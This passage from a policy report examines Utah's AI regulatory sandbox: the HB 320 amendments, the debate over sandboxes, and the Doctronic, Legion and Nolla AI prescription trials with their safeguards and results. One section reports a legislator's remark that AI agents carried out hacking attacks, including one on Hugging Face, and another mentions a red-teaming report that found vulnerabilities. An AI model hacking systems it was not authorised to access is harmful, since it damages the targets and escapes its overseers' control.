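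The policy must aim to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human therapist. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, praised this clause to MultiState because regulators often demand perfection from machines but not from people. The comparison is sensible but will be hard to apply until someone measures how often human therapists harm clients.

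According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026), a supplier filing a policy pays $400 and certifies that the policy meets the statute, and it might lose the defence if the policy falls short. Filing does not mean that the state has approved the chatbot. Suppliers file with the Licensing Division, although MultiState wrote that they file with the Consumer Protection Division.

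### What HB 320 changed

The legislature rewrote the agreement programme in 2026 through HB 320, which was sponsored by Representative Paul Cutler and Senator Cullimore and took effect on 6 May. The 2024 Act had defined mitigation as terms on restitution to users, cure periods, reduced fines and "other terms" suited to the technology. The first three describe ElizaChat's agreement fairly well, but only the fourth could cover Dentacor's. The new definition expressly allows a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with" it, which gives the Office a stronger legal basis for what it was already doing.

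HB 320 also created joint interpretation agreements, which clarify how an existing law applies to a product without relaxing it. The clinic with an appointment bot could use one to settle whether booking a visit counts as part of medical care under the disclosure rule. The answer would be temporary, because these agreements have the same time limits as the others. It also probably would not bind a judge in a private lawsuit. Courts, public schools, universities and local governments can now be parties to both kinds of agreement. That could extend the agreements to legal services, which the Department of Commerce does not regulate.

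A company can now get two 12-month extensions instead of one, which raises the maximum length of a trial from 24 months to 36. The Office must audit each company regularly while its agreement is in effect.

Other changes loosened the statute. HB 320 repealed section 13-72-304, which had required companies to report harm to consumers immediately. That duty now depends on the terms of each agreement and on any reporting rules the Office makes. Some of the Office's later health agreements require a report of a severe adverse event within 24 hours, but a future agreement could allow longer. The bill also deleted the Office's duties to set benchmarks with participants, assess the outcomes, and make rules on participants' data use and cybersecurity. The Office says it still approves every benchmark before signing, so practice may not change much under the present staff, but a later director would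 have more freedom to neglect measurement.

### The argument over sandboxes

Supporters think legislators write better rules after watching a technology in use, and Cox and Busse again cite the late response to social media. A sandbox also limits the damage from a mistake, because it relaxes one rule for one company and the state can withdraw the relief at will. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) adds the political argument that established interest groups can easily lobby against each exemption that comes before a legislature, and that letting an office grant exemptions bypasses those groups. That is an advantage if the groups are protecting their incomes, but licensed professionals may also know something about the risks, and the Office now consults the licensing boards on clinical proposals.

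The Utah Office of AI Policy may have too few staff to supervise the participating companies. Its *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* promises independent checks that the AI does what it claims "every day it's in use", and the Office has now named at least seven participants. It can reply that the agencies share the work, that outside clinicians review proposals and that third-party evaluators will vet new ones. These arrangements are reasonable for a handful of trials but would not be enough for hundreds. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours the programme, concedes that negotiating with one company at a time scales badly. It wants sandboxes to move towards waivers for any product that meets a set performance benchmark.

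That change would also help with a second worry, that the Office is too close to the companies it supervises. The foundation acknowledges that a state risks favoring firms when it grants relief to them by name. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Testimonials* carries praise from the heads of ElizaChat and Dentacor, which is odd for a supervisor to display. When 40 residents met in September 2026 to discuss AI policy, the headline of KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026) quoted the advice to "Learn from experts, not from lobbyists".

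In the Office's defence, it publishes its agreements and needs another agency to sign them. It has charged no fees, so it does not depend on the companies for money. HB 452 also restricts how chatbot companies can use data they might have wanted to sell. However, the Office needs willing companies if it is to have results to show legislators before its chapter lapses in July 2027.

Small trials also cannot rule out rare harms. If 300 students use an app and none is seriously harmed, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates of harm above about 1%. At a rate of 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of no cases among 300 students. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 students without a single case. Volunteers may also differ from later users, and the company supplies most of the data.

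Sandbox trials are worth running because even a small one can reveal frequent problems, such as an AI that often disagrees with clinicians, and because many companies would otherwise launch without reporting anything to the state. But a year without reported problems does not prove that a product is safe enough for everyone.

### Similar schemes elsewhere

Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*, written in early 2026, listed Texas and Delaware alongside Utah as states with AI sandboxes or similar programmes. In Texas, the Department of Information Resources and any other relevant agency must approve a trial, and applicants must assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety. Delaware had only ordered work on a sandbox for AI agents, and its officials were still drafting the bill in January. The law firm Hooper Lundy adds Arizona to the list. Sandbox bills in Oklahoma, Pennsylvania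 and Ohio failed in 2025, although Ohio's was not specific to AI.

U.S. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI developers seek waivers from federal regulations, including the Food and Drug Administration's approval requirements, which Utah cannot relax. The waivers could last up to ten years, more than three times Utah's new limit. The bill made no progress in 2025. Utah congressman Mike Kennedy has urged Congress to adopt his state's approach, according to PYMNTS.

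### Boyd on extinction risk

At the September 2026 committee meeting, legislators asked Boyd about extinction risk from AI. Boyd replied that entities far more capable than humans could be dangerous, but that AI had not yet become "a real extinction level risk", and that the Office was not recommending a state plan for one. KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* reports that Representative Ken Ivory, who had been listening to podcasts about existential stakes, pressed him on why he was not more worried. Boyd said that the recent hacking by AI agents involved advanced models the public could not use. Details of such attacks, including one by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, had become public only afterwards, and Boyd said that nobody knew whether companies had disclosed every problem. He suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers and requiring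 companies to report their models' capabilities.

Those measures would require new legislation, because the Office's agreements bind only companies that ask Utah for help with a state rule, and a laboratory can train a dangerous model without asking. Senator Dan McCay was wary of going further. He said companies already face legal consequences if their technology causes harm, and he feared that too much oversight would let Chinese laboratories overtake American ones.

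## The AI prescription trials

The Office's most disputed trial uses an AI made by Doctronic, a New York start-up, to judge whether to renew a patient's existing prescription. The danger is that a patient might keep taking a medicine that is no longer safe for them. Doctronic, the Office and the Licensing Division signed a mitigation agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The trial began that December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

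### What the Doctronic agreement allowed

The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The drug list attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has about 190 entries, including allergy tablets, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners.

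A patient pays $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026). The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. The AI then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

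Under the agreement, the Licensing Division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice or for breaking certain telehealth rules, as long as the company follows its safety plan. The AI is also exempt from the usual requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients.

The division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of AI Policy's assurance that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". Once the AI can send renewals by itself, the named doctor may not see a renewal before the patient collects the pills.

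Patients can still sue, and privacy and disclosure laws still apply. The agreement also bars Doctronic from selling patients' data or using it for advertising, even in anonymised form. The company must cover users' complaints in its monthly reports to the Office. If it learns that a renewal caused harm, it must report that too, but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so. A final report covering any incidents of harm is due within 30 days of the agreement's end. The signed agreement is still headed "Draft", and it cites two licensing provisions under Title 59 of the Utah Code, which covers taxes, instead of Title 58.

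### Did the Act authorise it?

Doctronic's agreement depends mostly on a catch-all phrase at the end of the Act's definition of mitigation. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2024) gives it as "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology. Courts often interpret such a phrase in light of the specific items before it, and here those items (restitution, cure periods and reduced fines) all soften the consequences of breaking a rule. On that reading, "other terms" might cover extra reporting or a limit on users, but not a year's permission to do work that the law reserves for licensed people.

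Other parts of the 2024 Act support the Office's position. A participant had to obey every requirement "not expressly waived or modified" by its agreement, which implies that an agreement could waive some. A company also had to show that its product's benefits might outweigh the risks from "mitigated enforcement of regulations". And licensing agencies ordinarily have some discretion over which violations to pursue.

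The Office probably has the better argument, but the Act gave it little support for such a large exemption. The agreement goes beyond a promise not to enforce, because it states that Doctronic "may" authorise renewals. It also preserves the legal remedies of every part of the state except the Licensing Division, so on its face it would not stop a prosecutor from bringing a case over unlicensed practice.

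HB 320 has since explicitly authorized such exemptions, but the Utah Legislature did not make that change retroactive, so the original Doctronic agreement still depends on the 2024 wording.

Utah also cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Federal action is therefore less likely for now, but the agency could change its position.

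### Three phases

The agreement reduces doctors' review of the AI's prescription renewals in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor must review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI can send renewals directly, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic must measure, among other things, how often doctors agree with the AI, but the signed agreement sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. The original threshold also did not distinguish between drugs, so the AI could have handled 250 patients on blood pressure pills and then started renewing blood thinners without a doctor's prior review.

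In January, Doctronic told Medical Economics about a stricter rule that would have doctors review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The Office later added a similar rule to the agreement. Each group of medicines now advances separately, once 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the Office approves. If the groups match the roughly nine classes in the drug list, doctors will review about 2,250 renewals in advance.

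Much of the news coverage left out the trial's first phase, in which a doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Fortune (2026) wrote in January that an AI was prescribing medication with "no doctor required", and Axios described prescriptions filled by a bot rather than a doctor. In July, Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, still wrote that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. The trial was in its first phase in both months. The headlines described a planned later phase, which is a fair thing to worry about but had not begun.

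### The Medical Licensing Board objects

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the Licensing Division, asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need changing, the patient may have developed side effects, or another drug may now interact with the medicine. Without that check, they said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

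The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Boyd and the Licensing Division's director, Mark Steinagel, replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They invited the board to examine the trial's data and help assess future proposals. In a footnote, they also complained that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

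On safety, the two sides were partly arguing about different phases. The doctors' reviews, which the board's letter does not mention, address much of its case for an immediate halt, but not its objection to later phases, when the AI would send renewals before doctors reviewed them. The board's complaint about consultation is stronger. Doctronic's own proposal presented the trial as a chance for the state medical board to learn and promised to share the results with it, so it was strange to leave the board out until after the launch.

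The board also suggested that financial motives had overridden patient safety. Boyd and Steinagel replied that the state does not promote any private company. That may be true of their intentions, but the department's January announcement of the trial was titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

The consumer group Public Citizen soon joined the dispute with its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which rejected the idea that renewing a prescription is a low-risk administrative task. In June, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable. This demand is narrower than suspension because it would let the first phase continue.

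Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, wrote in JAMA Health Forum that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an AI error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She also warned that companies may significantly change a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The Office later listed Mello as a member of its health care advisory group.

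### The Office's memorandum of 6 May

Critics had also objected that the AI could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys are failing or a specialist recently told them to stop taking a medicine. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to records but decided against it. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and record why any patients decline.

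The Office argued that a strict requirement would hold the AI to a higher standard than people. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of some medicines without the prescriber's approval, and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. The Office also cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and feared that a requirement would exclude many of them.

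That last argument is weaker than it looks, because under the strict option patients without accessible records could still have used the service after a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. The Office also acknowledged that past records matter most for long-term illness, the trial's main target.

The Office's claim that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring is also hard to accept. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and several statins, which lower cholesterol. Earlier in the same memorandum, the Office gives kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as examples of useful information in a patient's records.

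The Office did propose tighter rules for some drugs:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.
- Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, should answer questions about bleeding before each refill. They should also see a doctor at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file.
- The AI should not renew short courses of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor at day 60 and then every quarter.
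- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a doctor at day 90.

The memorandum also covered Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the malpractice disclaimer deleted and the cap lifted for claims over AI renewals. The October agreement had preserved patients' legal remedies despite the state's waiver, but Doctronic's terms could still have given the company an argument against paying an injured patient. The Office should have caught this before the trial began.

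Some of these changes have happened. The Utah Office of AI Policy reports that flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, are off the list. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the Office's slides for the Medical Licensing Board, also lists improved requirements for medical records, new liability terms and clearer procedures for certain drugs.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the trial's first five months. According to TechTarget, which quotes the state's data sheet, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. When the AI recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

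A higher figure of 97% has also circulated. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that this figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and agreed with the AI in most of them. This method can only raise the score, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved.

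The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not have known anything was missing. Agreement between a doctor and an AI is also only indirect evidence about what happens to patients.

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the AI handled 250 requests, for example, it would have recommended about 180 renewals. The first doctor would have questioned roughly 16 of those, and neither doctor would have agreed with about five. Even if the method were unbiased, a score of 97% on 180 cases would be consistent with a true rate from about 94% to 99%.

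The reviewers found 69% of the AI's referrals to a doctor appropriate and 31% too cautious. The Office welcomed this caution and said it was in no rush to reduce it. That is sensible, since an unnecessary referral takes some of a patient's time, while an unsafe renewal can put them in hospital.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes an earlier status report covering about three months of use. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside red-teaming report found vulnerabilities that a bad-faith user might exploit. The Office did not yet have robust evidence that the trial was helping patients, which is a significant gap because better access to medicine was the trial's main purpose.

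The results support continuing the first phase but are too weak to justify removing doctors' prior review. The state had not removed that review when the American College of Physicians wrote in June. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing all refill orders and that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon.

The original 12-month term ended in late October. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it must decide whether to continue the trial, and its published guidance mentions neither an extension nor a move to the second phase. If the term was not extended, the Licensing Division's promise not to enforce its rules has lapsed.

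### Legion Health and the October trials

The Office's next prescribing agreement, with Legion Health, was narrower. The company's AI renews psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, for patients who already take them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), and it must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

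Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, Legion's sets minimum scores. Doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short, although the two companies may count disagreements differently.

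In October 2026 the state announced three more trials. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as first-time acne prescriptions, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. August AI runs the refill trial, and Expect Fitness runs the pelvic floor trial, which offers symptom screening and physical therapy exercises. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually run without human review.

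The acne trial, run by Nolla Health, differs most from the earlier ones. When an AI renews a prescription, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug, but Nolla's AI does both itself. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

The Office has kept the medical risk low. Nolla's AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug often called Accutane. It must block or refer anyone under 18, anyone with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. The pregnancy check probably depends on what the patient tells the AI, so it will miss someone who does not yet know they are pregnant.

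At first, two independent Utah-licensed doctors must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. If doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI never misses a mandatory stop, Nolla can apply to switch to weekly reviews after the fact. The last stage requires a monthly check of at least 10% of cases. After a severe adverse event, doctors must again review every case before the prescription goes to a pharmacy.

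An AI that makes diagnoses can advance with a lower score than Legion's AI, which only renews existing prescriptions. This seems odd, but it is defensible if mistakes with acne creams do less harm than mistakes with psychiatric drugs, and if two doctors catch errors that one would miss. The Office should still explain how it chose the numbers, because companies will treat them as precedents.

Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state also announced outside evaluators. Third parties approved by the Office will carry out clinical and technical checks on new proposals. During a trial, auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine de-identified records of the AI's decisions and test its safeguards. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two of the state's big health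 systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the programme.

These evaluators could supply some of the independent evidence that the American College of Physicians asked for, especially if they check the AI's decisions and also look for facts it failed to collect. The Medical Licensing Board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office and reviews proposals before approval. In its slides for the board, the Office asked for help with about 40 proposals.
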